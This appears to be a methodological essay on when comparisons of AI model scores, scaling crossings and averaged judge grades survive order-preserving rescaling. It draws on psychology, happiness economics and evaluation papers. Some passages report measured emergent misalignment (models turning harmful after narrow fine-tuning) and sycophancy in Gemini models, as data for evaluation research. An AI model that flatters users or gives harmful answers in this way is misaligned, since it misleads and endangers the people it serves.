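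If the score can be rescaled by any increasing function, we can interpret an interaction only when it is a crossover, where the order on one factor depends on the level of the other. We have to check both factors. Suppose family A rises from 40 to 60 as its models grow, while family B falls from 35 to 25. The curves never cross, but larger models score higher in family A and lower in family B, so the gap widens under every increasing rescaling.

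Knowing more about the function can justify some other claims. If each equal gain in ability adds less to the success rate than the one before, a gap that widens towards higher scores must also widen in ability. A gap that narrows towards higher scores, as in the first example, remains ambiguous. An S-shaped function, a common assumption for accuracy, doesn't help because it steepens in one part and flattens in another.

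With three families and three sizes, we can sometimes rule out parallel curves even if none of them cross. The scores below come from Loftus's paper, with families and sizes in place of his unnamed factors:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family R | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Family Q | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Family P | 10 | 35 | 55 |

If some rescaling made the curves parallel, each new score would be the sum of a number for the family and a number for the size. R's medium model beats Q's large one, and Q's small model beats P's medium one, so

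R + medium > Q + large

Q + small > P + medium

Adding these inequalities and cancelling Q and "medium" from both sides gives R + small > P + large. But R's small model scores 50 and P's large model scores 55, so no such rescaling exists. The scores violate a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation. This means that at least one of the gaps changes with size under every rescaling, but it doesn't show which gap changes or whether it widens or narrows.

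A comparison of two families at two sizes involves three effects: the average difference between the families, the average difference between the sizes, and the interaction. *Buy three but get only two*, a later paper in the same tradition, gives an even simpler rule, that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the earlier example with a crossing, B averages 50 over the two sizes and A averages 45, and this difference is the smallest effect. If we relabel B's 30 as 0, the crossing remains, but B's average falls to 35, so A is now better on average.

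### How well researchers know the distinction

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revisited the subject 33 years after Loftus. They call an interaction removable if some monotone transformation can make its lines parallel, and nonremovable if none can. Their first example is a drive of 100 kilometres. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The same increase in speed saves different amounts of time, although speed and travel time both give the same ranking of journeys from fastest to slowest.

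Their second example is about whether people forget faster after learning something well. They assume, for illustration, that the chance of recalling a word depends on the amount x of information in memory:

chance of recall = 1 − exp(−(x/50)⁶)

Suppose recall falls from 95% to 65% after thorough study and from 60% to 30% after brief study. Both groups lose 30 percentage points, but by the formula, the first group's information falls from 60.0 to 50.4 and the second group's from 49.3 to 42.1, so the first group loses more. The problem can also arise without scores near 0% or 100%. In a standard model of quick decisions, slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds represents a much larger loss in evidence quality than slowing from 600 to 650.

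Wagenmakers and colleagues also added a category to Loftus's scheme, the "borderline nonremovable" interaction, in which two curves touch at one end. Such an interaction is nonremovable in theory because rescaling preserves ties, but researchers can rarely show that two conditions are exactly equal. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none, especially if the task was so hard that everybody guessed. Scaling curves often have this shape. If two families are both at chance when small and family A is ahead when large, the gap has widened on every labelling, provided that the small models are truly tied.

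They then checked in four ways whether psychologists knew about the distinction:

- Other researchers had cited Loftus's article 144 times in 32 years, or about 4.5 times a year.
- None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned that a transformation can remove some interactions.
- Of 100 people who answered a questionnaire, mostly students and professors of psychology, only four recognized a removable interaction as removable. More than half agreed with a conclusion about memory that depended on it.
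- The 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* reported 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Only four of them, or 6%, were nonremovable.

Nearly half of the interactions in the journal were hard to classify because the articles didn't report enough statistical tests. None of the articles cited Loftus. The questionnaire was less representative, since many people took it at one Dutch psychology department or at a seminar on formal models. But people at such a seminar should know more about scales than most psychologists, so the true rate of recognition may be lower than 4%.

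One remedy is to try several transformations, as Robertson suggested for search-engine measures. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control*, a study of working memory, warns that its main interactions are removable and reports that they persisted when the researchers took logarithms of the response times. Trying several transformations helps if there are few plausible scales and the researchers have tried them all. But even if a removable interaction survives these checks, some other transformation will remove it.

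Matching the starting scores is a better remedy. To compare forgetting in young and old people, researchers first give each person enough study time to recall half of the words, then test which group remembers more after a delay. Because both groups start from the same score, the group that ends higher has lost less on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. The same design works for model families. Suppose A's 1-billion-parameter model ties with B's 10-billion-parameter model. If A's 10-billion model then beats B's 100-billion model, A gained more from the tenfold increase in size on every such scale.

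### Model designs that change places

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) concluded that the best model design can change with scale. They compared ten architectures by training over 100 models, with roughly 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They pretrained every model for the same number of steps on the same web text, then fine-tuned it on sets of language-understanding tasks, including SuperGLUE.

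The clearest case in their results is a comparison between the standard ("vanilla") Transformer and the GLU-Transformer, which replaces some of its layers with a gated version. These are their SuperGLUE scores:

| Size | Vanilla | GLU | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65.3 | 67.4 | GLU |
| Base | 74.0 | 74.5 | GLU |
| Large | 78.3 | 74.3 | Vanilla |
| XL | 81.5 | 82.9 | GLU |

The two designs swap the lead twice, and no monotone rescaling of the scores can change that. The comparison is also fair in terms of compute, since both designs use the same amount per pass at the first two sizes and the winner uses slightly less at the last two. But both crossings depend on the large GLU model, which scored a little lower than the base model on all three task sets. If something went wrong with that model, GLU may really have led at every size.

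Another example from Tay and colleagues is weaker. They write that the Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, does well against the vanilla Transformer at the smallest sizes but not at larger ones. Its small model leads on SuperGLUE by 66.2 to 65.3, but it uses more compute and has 79 million parameters to the vanilla model's 60 million, so its extra size could explain the lead. For an ordinal score, a comparison is safest when the better model is no larger. The 738-million-parameter vanilla model meets this condition when it beats the 1-billion-parameter Evolved Transformer by 78.3 to 77.1.

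Horizontal gaps in the same data are large enough to remain despite such complications. The Performer, designed to process long texts efficiently, scores lower with 739 million parameters than the vanilla Transformer with 16 million on all three task sets. It would therefore need more than 46 times as many parameters as the vanilla Transformer to match its scores, if it could match them at all. The Funnel Transformer scores 68.0 on SuperGLUE with 2.9 billion parameters. The vanilla Transformer passes that level between 60 and 223 million, so the horizontal gap is a factor of 13 to 48. In compute per pass, the gap is only a factor of about 3.5 to 11, because the Funnel Transformer does less arithmetic per parameter. These ranges don't depend on the spacing of the scores, but anyone quoting them has to state the measure of training scale.

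Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each design's results and found that the vanilla Transformer generally had the steepest slope, which they describe as the best scaling behaviour. But rescaling can change which slope is steeper. In the first example of this section, B has the steeper slope, but relabelling 70 as 100 makes A's slope steeper.

The same kind of claim is still common. *ADAGE* (2026), a study of how well models understand analogies, reports that Google's Gemma 3 family shows the "steepest scaling" of four families, rising from chance to 70.1% on a test in Arabic. This comparison of steepness doesn't survive monotone rescaling either. What does survive is the finding that Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model beats Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter model, which scores 67.4% on the same test.

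### Choosing training data with small models

Labs face the same problem when they choose training data. They can't afford to train a large model on every candidate dataset, so they often train a small model on each and pick the dataset whose model scores highest. This works only if the datasets rank in the same order at the small size and the large one.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models' scores show which of two training datasets is better for a larger model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination, and tested them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each pair of datasets, the true winner is the one with the higher average score at 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models' scores identify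 the true winner.

Decision accuracy uses only the sign of each difference, so it survives rescaling, but forecast error does not. If a method predicts 40 and the model scores 50, the relative error is 20%, and squaring both scores raises it to 36%. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of what makes benchmarks reliable, notes that decision accuracy is equivalent to Kendall's rank correlation apart from shift and scale. Without ties, the correlation is twice the decision accuracy minus one, so a decision accuracy of 50% gives a correlation of zero and is no better than tossing a coin.

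Choosing by the results of the 150-million-parameter models gave the right dataset in about 80% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. The small models were still efficient. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so one with 150 million parameters needed only about 2% of the compute of one with 1 billion.

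Ranking models at a single size cannot predict a crossing between that size and the target. Extrapolating a curve for each dataset could, so Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways to do it. Their main method predicts loss from compute, then uses an S-shaped function to predict accuracy from loss. None of the eight gave better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute. They infer from the 80% that few pairs of datasets permanently change order, although they also saw curves cross frequently. Both can be true, because two curves that cross twice end up in their original order. Some of the crossings may also be noise, which they found hard to distinguish from real changes in order.

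Small models sometimes fail to predict the order of large ones because a benchmark is too hard to rank the small models. On two coding benchmarks, decision accuracy was close to chance when Magnusson and colleagues used the small models' accuracy, but rose to about 80% when they used the probability of the correct answer. They could use probability for the small models and accuracy for the large ones because the method only compares models of the same size. On two mathematics benchmarks, switching the small models' metric didn't help. Decision accuracy exceeded 80% only when they also judged the large models by probability, which changes the question from which model solves more problems to which model gives the right answers a higher probability.

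Other researchers have used the same 25 datasets to look for better small-scale scores. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) ranks the datasets for a target model of 1.2 billion parameters using models with fewer than 100 million. Patel and colleagues, whose token statistics predicted the order of 18 existing models, report that these statistics rank the datasets as well as direct testing does, while using roughly 10,000 times less compute. This difference in compute is a horizontal gap between the two methods, so it would survive any relabelling of decision accuracy.

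### When the training settings decide the winner

Training choices can also cause a crossing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original dataset gave better results at one typical learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), but the other version did better at a slightly higher rate that was also typical.

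Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in loss on the test text is approximately

−ηa + η²b

where a measures how well the training data points the model towards the test text, and b measures how much the step overshoots. When η is tiny, the dataset with the larger a wins. As η grows, the second term matters more and can reverse the order.

A lab that trains a large model usually tunes the learning rate for the dataset it has chosen. Wang and colleagues therefore want small models to predict which dataset is best after tuning. Their criterion is only that the difference in loss between two datasets has the same sign for the small models as for the tuned large ones. To meet it, they train the small models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, cutting the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raised the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter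 models and tuned 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95. The low rate makes the small models worse, but they only need to rank the datasets correctly.

Tay and colleagues similarly warn that they scaled up their largest Switch Transformer poorly, so its low score may be weak evidence about the design.

### Crossings that may not be there

A crossing survives only rescalings that both families share. Suppose a more generous judge grades family B in the first example and turns its 20 and 50 into 60 and 65. B's models keep their order, but B now leads at the small size and A at the large one, a crossing created entirely by the change of judge. Researchers therefore need to give both families the same questions, instructions and scoring rules before they look for crossings. Even then, a crossing between averages of graded ratings may depend on how the grades are numbered. A crossing between close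 scores also needs a statistical test, such as the one for removable interactions in *The monotonic linear model* (2024).

Two curves that never cross in an experiment may cross at a larger size. *DataDecide* stops at 1 billion parameters, so its 80% figure is not direct evidence about models a hundred times larger. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) warns that the best architecture at a small scale may not be the best at a large one.

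Extending the curves doesn't solve this, because the predicted crossing depends on the vertical scale. Suppose A scores 40 and 50 at two sizes, the second ten times the first, while B scores 20 and 35. The gap shrinks from 20 to 15, so if we extend straight lines through the scores, B catches up after three more tenfold increases in size. If we square the scores first, the gap grows from 1,200 to 1,275, and the lines don't meet at any larger size.

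The prediction can also depend on which models are in the sample. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures small models' tendency to repeat an action they have just seen fail. A straight line fitted to the results predicts that the tendency will disappear at 37.6 billion parameters, well beyond the size of the models tested. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. *Feedback That Backfires* reports the 37.6 billion figure only to argue against relying on it.

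## Scores averaged over graded responses

When each model has a single score, monotone rescaling can't change which of two models scores higher. But many safety evaluations grade each response, for example from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and then plot the average grade. If the grades are only ordinal, we can relabel them before averaging, as long as we keep their order, and this can change which model has the higher average.

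Suppose a judge rates two models' responses for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Half of model A's responses get a 1 and half get a 4, so its mean is 2.5. All of model B's responses get a 3, so B looks more harmful. If we relabel 4 as 10 and keep the other grades, the order of the responses doesn't change. But A's mean rises to 5.5 while B's stays at 3, so A now looks more harmful.

Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, give a similar example with the pairs (3, 5) and (1, 8). The first pair has the lower mean, 4 against 4.5, but relabelling 3 as 4 and 5 as 7 raises it to 5.5, above the second pair's. They conclude that comparing two means is meaningless on an ordinal scale. This is right in general, but some comparisons of means hold under every order-preserving relabelling, and a short formula shows which ones.

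### Why the order can flip

Let the grades have labels v₁ < v₂ < … < v_K, and let Tₖ be the share of a model's responses graded at level k or above. Call this a threshold share. Then

mean = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)T₂ + (v₃ − v₂)T₃ + … + (v_K − v_{K−1})T_K

The label of a response starts at v₁, increases by the gap v₂ − v₁ if the response reaches level 2, and increases by v₃ − v₂ if it also reaches level 3. A response at level 3 therefore has the label v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂) = v₃. In the average over all responses, each gap is weighted by the share of responses that reach the higher of its two levels.

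Relabelling the grades can turn the gaps into any positive numbers, but it leaves the threshold shares alone. In the example they are:

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Gap with labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Gap with labels 1, 2, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or above | 50% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 or above | 50% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 1 | 7 |

Subtracting B's mean from A's cancels v₁ and leaves the sum of each gap times the difference in threshold shares. With the original labels this is −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. With the new ones it is −0.5 − 0.5 + 3.5 = 2.5. A leads at the top threshold and trails at the other two, so which mean is higher depends on how large the top gap is relative to the others.

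### When the order is safe

One model first-order dominates another if its share of responses at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one level. When two models have different means, the order of those means stays the same under every relabelling exactly when one model dominates the other.

If A dominates B, none of the differences in threshold shares is negative and at least one is positive. Their sum is still positive when each is multiplied by a positive gap, so A has the higher mean whatever the labels. If neither dominates and their threshold shares aren't identical, A leads at some threshold and B leads at another. Either one can then have the higher mean if the gap at a threshold where it leads is wide enough.

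Accuracy is the special case with two grades, right and wrong. With only one threshold, the model with the larger share of right answers dominates, which is why the problem didn't come up for exact match.

A published mean still carries some ordinal information. If A has a higher mean than B on the researchers' labelling, A must lead at at least one threshold, so B can't dominate A. Either A is ahead on every labelling or the order depends on the labels.

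For a scaling curve, we apply the same test to each pair of neighbouring sizes. A rising mean keeps rising under every relabelling exactly when each model dominates the next smaller one. In other words, none of the threshold curves may fall anywhere, and at least one of them must rise at every step. Here is a family that fails the test:

| Model | 2 or above | 3 or above | 4 | Mean with labels 1, 2, 3, 4 |
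|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 35% | 15% | 5% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 4% | 1.79 |
| 4 | 60% | 35% | 10% | 2.05 |

The mean rises throughout, but the share of 4s falls by one percentage point between the second and third models. If the gap between 3 and 4 is g and the other gaps are 1, the mean changes at that step by 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.01g, so it falls when g is more than 25. A gap that large may not be absurd if a 3 is a rude reply and a 4 is a working recipe for a poison.

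### Crossings that move

A crossing between two single-score curves stays where it is under any shared rescaling, but a crossing between two mean curves can move. Take three grades and suppose that family A has the same threshold shares at every size, while family B's shares rise in a straight line against the logarithm of size:

| Parameters | A, 2 or above | A, 3 | B, 2 or above | B, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
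| 1 billion | 60% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 billion | 60% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| 100 billion | 60% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

B overtakes A at 1 billion parameters on the lower threshold and at 100 billion on the upper one. With labels 1, 2 and 3, the means cross at 10 billion, where both are 2.0. With labels 1, 4 and 5, the lower threshold counts three times as much as the upper one, and the crossing moves to about 3 billion. With labels 1, 2 and 11, the crossing moves to about 63 billion.

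Changing the labels can move the crossing anywhere between 1 and 100 billion, but not outside that range. A dominates below 1 billion and B dominates above 100 billion, so the labels don't affect which has the higher mean there. The same reasoning applies to any number of grades, provided that B overtakes A exactly once on each threshold. At any size strictly between the earliest and latest of these crossings, some thresholds favour A and others favour B, so some choice of gaps between the grades makes the means equal. (If the curves wobble, the means may cross several times within the range.) The finding that survives is therefore an interval of sizes, which researchers can read off the threshold curves.

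### Reporting one cut-off or all of them

Safety researchers often report the share of responses beyond a cut-off instead of a mean. This is routine in work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow data starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual rule. A judge model gives each response two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence condition excludes gibberish.

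Relabelling the grades doesn't change a count like this. The cut-off is itself a grade, so we relabel it along with the others, and the same responses fall below it as before. We could even relabel the two scales separately, since each condition involves only one of them.

*Position* (2026), which argues that research on misaligned models needs stronger evidence, applied the rule to models trained on odd but harmless preferences. Each model gave 150 responses to each of eight prompts. Among coherent responses, 54 of 918 (5.88%) were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) were misaligned after training on a taste for scatological content. Because these are frequencies, we can say that the first rate is 1.3 times the second. As with exact match, a jump in such a rate between two model sizes would be a change in how often the response occurs.

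But this fact holds only for that cut-off. Suppose all the first model's other responses score above 90, while a fifth of the second model's responses score between 30 and 50. With a cut-off of 50, the second model would look much worse. A single threshold curve therefore supports claims about responses at least as bad as its cut-off, but not the general claim that one model is more misaligned. Researchers also need to choose the cut-off before they look at the curves, because with 100 thresholds to try, one may well give a sharp rise or a convenient ranking.

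The full set of threshold curves avoids this choice and contains all the ordinal information in the grades. Subtracting each threshold share from the one below it gives the share of responses at each grade. Readers can then use those shares to compute the mean under any labels. A five-point scale requires four curves.

*Position* scores each response by averaging the grades the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 80% to a score of 10 and 20% to a score of 90. The average is 26, which is below the threshold of 30, so the response counts as misaligned. If we relabel 10 as 20 before averaging, and leave 30 and 90 unchanged, the average is 34 and the response no longer counts. Using the judge's most probable grade instead of the average would prevent this kind of relabeling from changing the count.

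### Two comparisons of larger and smaller models

*PediatricAnxietyBench* (2025) tests how safely language models answer anxious parents who ask about a child's health. It scores each answer for safety and compares Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) with Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

| | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean safety score | 4.95 | 6.26 |
| Share of answers scoring below 3 | 12.0% | 4.8% |
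| Share with an inappropriate diagnosis | 14.9% | 8.8% |

The two shares are frequencies, so relabelling the safety score doesn't affect them. The order of the means is certain to survive every monotone rescaling only if the larger model's scores first-order dominate the smaller model's. At the one published cut-off, 95.2% of the larger model's answers score 3 or above, against 88.0% of the smaller model's. A bar chart in the same paper also shows the larger model getting upper scores more often. These results are consistent with dominance, but dominance requires the larger model to have at least as large a share of answers at or above every score level. If 5% of the smaller model's answers got the highest score and only 4% of the larger model's did, stretching the top of the scale far enough would reverse the order of the means.

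*PediatricAnxietyBench* also reports an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.58, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. This number changes with the labels even under dominance, so it isn't comparable with an effect size on another scale. Apart from the labels, the two models come from different Llama releases, so size may not explain the whole difference between them. The score is also a weighted composite in which expressing uncertainty and urging parents to seek care count for more than surface-level compliance. Different weights could change the order of the answers, while relabelling always preserves it.

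A larger model can also do worse than a smaller one. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) graded Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with a mean score of 1.94 compared with 1.71. In the next generation the order reversed, with 1.46 for Pro and 1.53 for Flash. *The Granularity Gap* describes this as a 0.29-point improvement in the relationship between capability and safety.

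The 0.29 is a difference between two vertical gaps, so it doesn't survive relabelling. The reversal would survive if Flash dominated Pro on the sycophancy grades in the later generation and Pro dominated Flash in the earlier one, but we can't tell this from the means alone. Suppose that in the later generation 77% of Pro's responses got a 1 and 23% got a 3, while 47% of Flash's got a 1 and 53% got a 2. These invented shares give the published means of 1.46 and 1.53. If we relabel 3 as 4, Pro's mean becomes 1.69, and Pro is the more sycophantic model in both generations. The real shares may be very different, and a table of them would show whether the reversal survives, without new experiments.

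### The same problem in happiness surveys

Economists debated this problem in happiness research before anyone used language models as judges. *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) reviews the debate using an American survey that asks people to rate their happiness on a three-point scale starting at "not too happy". Researchers number the answers 1 to 3 and compare average happiness between groups. Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017) worked out when renumbering the answers, while keeping their order, can reverse such a comparison or the sign of an effect estimated by linear regression. The order of two means holds under every such renumbering only if one group's distribution first-order dominates the other's, and according to Chen and colleagues, happiness data usually don't meet this condition.

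One response is to stop averaging the grades and estimate the happiness behind them. The usual model, an ordered probit, assumes that happiness is normally distributed in each group and that people report a higher grade when their happiness passes a threshold. Bond and Lang (2019) showed that this doesn't solve the problem, because we can rescale the hidden quantity just as freely.

Their argument uses an exponential rescaling. If happiness H has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of exp(cH) is

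exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

Suppose happiness H is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 in group B. If we rescale H to exp(cH) with c = 1, the means become exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 for A and exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2 for B, so B now has the higher mean. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, where the more spread-out group has more people. If the happier group is also the more spread-out one, −exp(−cH) can reverse the order by stretching the bottom. These rescalings can reverse the order of any two normal distributions' means unless the standard deviations are equal, and Chen and colleagues report that tests routinely reject equality. Bond and Lang tried to reverse nine of the best-known findings in happiness research and succeeded with all nine.

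Dominance in the observed grades doesn't justify a claim about the underlying quantity either, as Goff (2022) explains in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*. Suppose responses have an underlying harmfulness from 0 to 100, and a judge grades them as medium from 30 and high from 60. Model A has half its responses at 40 and half at 61, while model B has 60% at 40 and 40% at 100. A dominates on the grades because more of its responses are high, but its mean harmfulness is 50.5 and B's is 64, because the grades don't reflect how far above 60 a response lies. First-order dominance on a 1–5 scale therefore supports the claim that a model gets worse grades on average, whatever increasing scores the grades are assigned, but not that its responses do more harm on average.

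Inferring the order of two groups' mean reports from their hidden happiness works better than the reverse. If one group is at least as happy as the other at every percentile, its mean report can't be lower, whatever the spacing of the grades. Goff writes the difference between the mean reports as a sum over percentiles, where each term is the difference in hidden happiness at that percentile multiplied by the average slope of the function that turns happiness into grades. The slope is never negative, so in this case no term in the sum is negative.

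This requires both groups to use the same standards. Wealthy people might call themselves satisfied more often than poor people do only because they need less happiness to say so. Goff's remedy is to compare groups whose standards should be alike on average, such as lottery winners and people who played and lost. When language models are graded, even a single judge with fixed instructions may be more lenient with some models than with others. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* estimates that GPT-4, as a judge on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, favours models from its own provider. Such favouritism can create first-order dominance between models of equal quality, and relabelling the scores will not reveal it.

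### Medians and other percentiles

Chen and colleagues recommend comparing medians. They define the median as the lowest grade with at least half of the responses at or below it. As Stevens noted, the median case stays the median under any increasing relabelling, so the order of two medians cannot reverse. The ordered probit assumes a symmetric distribution, in which the median equals the mean, so Chen and colleagues argue that Bond and Lang's nine findings stand if we read them as findings about medians. They also developed a method that doesn't assume a particular distribution, and used it to confirm that in the United States happiness rises with income at any one time but not as the country gets richer.

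On a short scale, the median discards a lot of information. A model with 51% of its responses graded 1 for harmfulness has the same median as a model with 100% graded 1. Misalignment rates of 5.88% and 4.52% would not show up in the median. The median can also exaggerate small changes. If a model family's responses are all graded 1 or 4, and the share of 4s rises from 48% to 52% between two sizes, the median jumps from 1 to 4. The median depends only on which threshold shares are above one half, so its curve changes in steps even if every threshold curve is smooth.

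The median is also ambiguous when exactly half the responses fall at or below one grade and the rest fall above it. In the opening example, half of model A's responses are 1s and half are 4s. By Chen and colleagues' definition, A's median is 1, below B's 3. Taking the upper of the two middle responses instead would make it 4, above B's. The textbook method of averaging the two gives 2.5, but makes the median depend on the labels again.

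Comparisons of other percentiles, like comparisons of medians, survive relabelling. Marichal and Mesiar list every way of combining a fixed number of scores so that comparisons between the results survive when all the scores are relabelled in the same way. If the result must also treat all the responses alike, change continuously with the scores, and equal x when every score is x, the only possibilities are the order statistics, which are the lowest score, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. For an odd number of scores, the median is the only order statistic that also treats the two ends of the scale alike.

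That symmetry isn't much use when the harm is rare. For misalignment, it makes more sense to look at the 5th percentile, the score that only the worst 5% of responses fall below. In *Position*, the 5th percentile is below 30 only for the model trained on aesthetic preferences, because it is the only one of the two with more than 5% of its responses scoring below 30.

The mode, or most common grade, also survives relabelling, but it isn't continuous and can fall when a response improves. The grades 1, 3 and 3 have a mode of 3. If the last response improves to 4, all three grades are equally common, and Marichal and Mesiar's rule of taking the lowest gives a mode of 1. The share of responses beyond a cut-off isn't on their list because it depends on a reference grade as well as on the scores.

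### Asking the judge to use a different scale

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the answers of eight models in six numerical formats: 0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 100, 0.3 to 0.7, 0.74 to 1.48 and −2.35 to 7.85. They then converted all the scores to a 0-to-100 scale. The eight models ranked in the same order by mean score in every format, both on the mathematics set MATH-500 and on Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult open-ended requests. This result could give the impression that averaging ordinal scores is harmless in practice.

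The eight models included a larger and a smaller model from each of three families. These are their means on Arena-Hard in three of the formats:

| Model | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100 | 0.74 to 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.1 | 89.5 | 84.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 83.6 | 83.2 | 75.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.3 | 68.5 | 59.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1 | 51.8 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.6 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 42.4 | 30.0 |

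The larger model scores higher than the smaller one in every family and format. But whether Gemma or Llama gains more from size depends on the scale used to grade the same responses. On the 0-to-5 scale, the gap between the larger and smaller models is 17.2 points for Gemma and 16.3 for Llama. On the 0-to-100 scale, it is 16.7 for Gemma and 17.2 for Llama.

The stable order is a good sign for this judge, but it doesn't test relabelling. All six formats use evenly spaced numbers, which stay evenly spaced when converted to a common range. None of the formats widens one gap between grades relative to the others, as the change from 4 to 10 did in the opening example.

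The judge also separated some answers on one scale that it had tied on another, so it didn't just relabel its old grades. In another part of the study, it graded 2,284 answers on scales from 0 to 5 and from 6.2 to 7.2. On the first scale, it gave 78.9% of the answers the maximum of 5. A strictly increasing relabelling would have kept these answers tied, so at least 78.9% would have shared a score on the second scale. But the most common score there, 7.0, covered only 58.5%.

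The judge also tended to give the round number 7.0 instead of the actual maximum of 7.2, and 7.0 becomes 80 on the common range. On MATH-500, 64.8% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale. When Kim and colleagues instructed the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, that share fell to 3.2%.

A new prompt therefore produces a new measurement. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, describe the difference with a model from educational testing. The probability that response j gets a grade of at least k under prompt p is

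P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the quality of the response, α measures how sharply the judge distinguishes quality under that prompt, and β is the quality needed for an even chance of reaching grade k. Both α and β can change with the prompt, while θ stays the same. Take α = 2 and a response with θ = 0.5. If β is 0, the response has a 73% chance of reaching the grade. If a new prompt moves β to 1, the chance falls to 27%. Renaming the grades would leave both α and β as they were.

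Choi and colleagues count typos, line breaks and synonyms as variations of one prompt, but treat a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own checks. By that standard, the six formats are six similar instruments. Their agreement makes the order of the eight models more credible, but the models were also fairly easy to tell apart, with Arena-Hard means from about 42 to 96 on the 0-to-5 scale. Kim and colleagues used only one judge for this comparison, and judges differ widely in how steady their scores are. On two sets of science and mathematics questions, moving from the 0-to-5 scale to the 0.74-to-1.48 scale changed 22.7% of GPT-5-mini's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

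Testing for relabelling takes less work than any of this, because the judge doesn't have to grade anything again. We compute the threshold shares from the existing grades and look for dominance.

### Averages over several benchmarks

Leaderboards often average a model's scores on several benchmarks. If each benchmark has its own ordinal scale, we can rescale each one separately, so far fewer features of the averaged curve survive than if they all shared one scale.

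Suppose model A scores 60 and 40 on two tests, while B scores 50 and 45. A has the higher mean, 50 against 47.5. Relabelling 45 as 60 on the second test alone raises B's mean to 55, above A's. Rankings by order statistics, such as the worst score, can also reverse. B has the better worst score, 45 against 40, but adding 30 to every score on the second test changes the worst scores to 60 for A and 50 for B.

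Marichal and Mesiar prove that if each benchmark's scale can be rescaled independently, the only continuous aggregates whose comparisons are always unchanged by monotone rescaling are those that depend on a single benchmark or give every model the same value. They call picking one score in this way a "dictatorial aggregation". We can still average accuracies as frequencies, because a model's mean accuracy on two tests is its chance of correctly answering a question drawn from a test chosen by coin toss. The theorem becomes a problem when we treat the mean as a measure of general ability or safety.

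Some safety scores can't be read as frequencies. *HarmProfile* (2026) measures how harmful a model's outputs are by averaging an automated evaluator's grade, from 0 to 1, with the model's win rate, which is how often a judge model finds its output more harmful than a rival's. If model A has a grade of 0.6 and a win rate of 0.5, and model B has a grade of 0.5 and a win rate of 0.7, B scores as more harmful, by 0.60 to 0.55. Relabelling the grade of 0.6 as 0.9 puts A ahead by 0.70 to 0.60.

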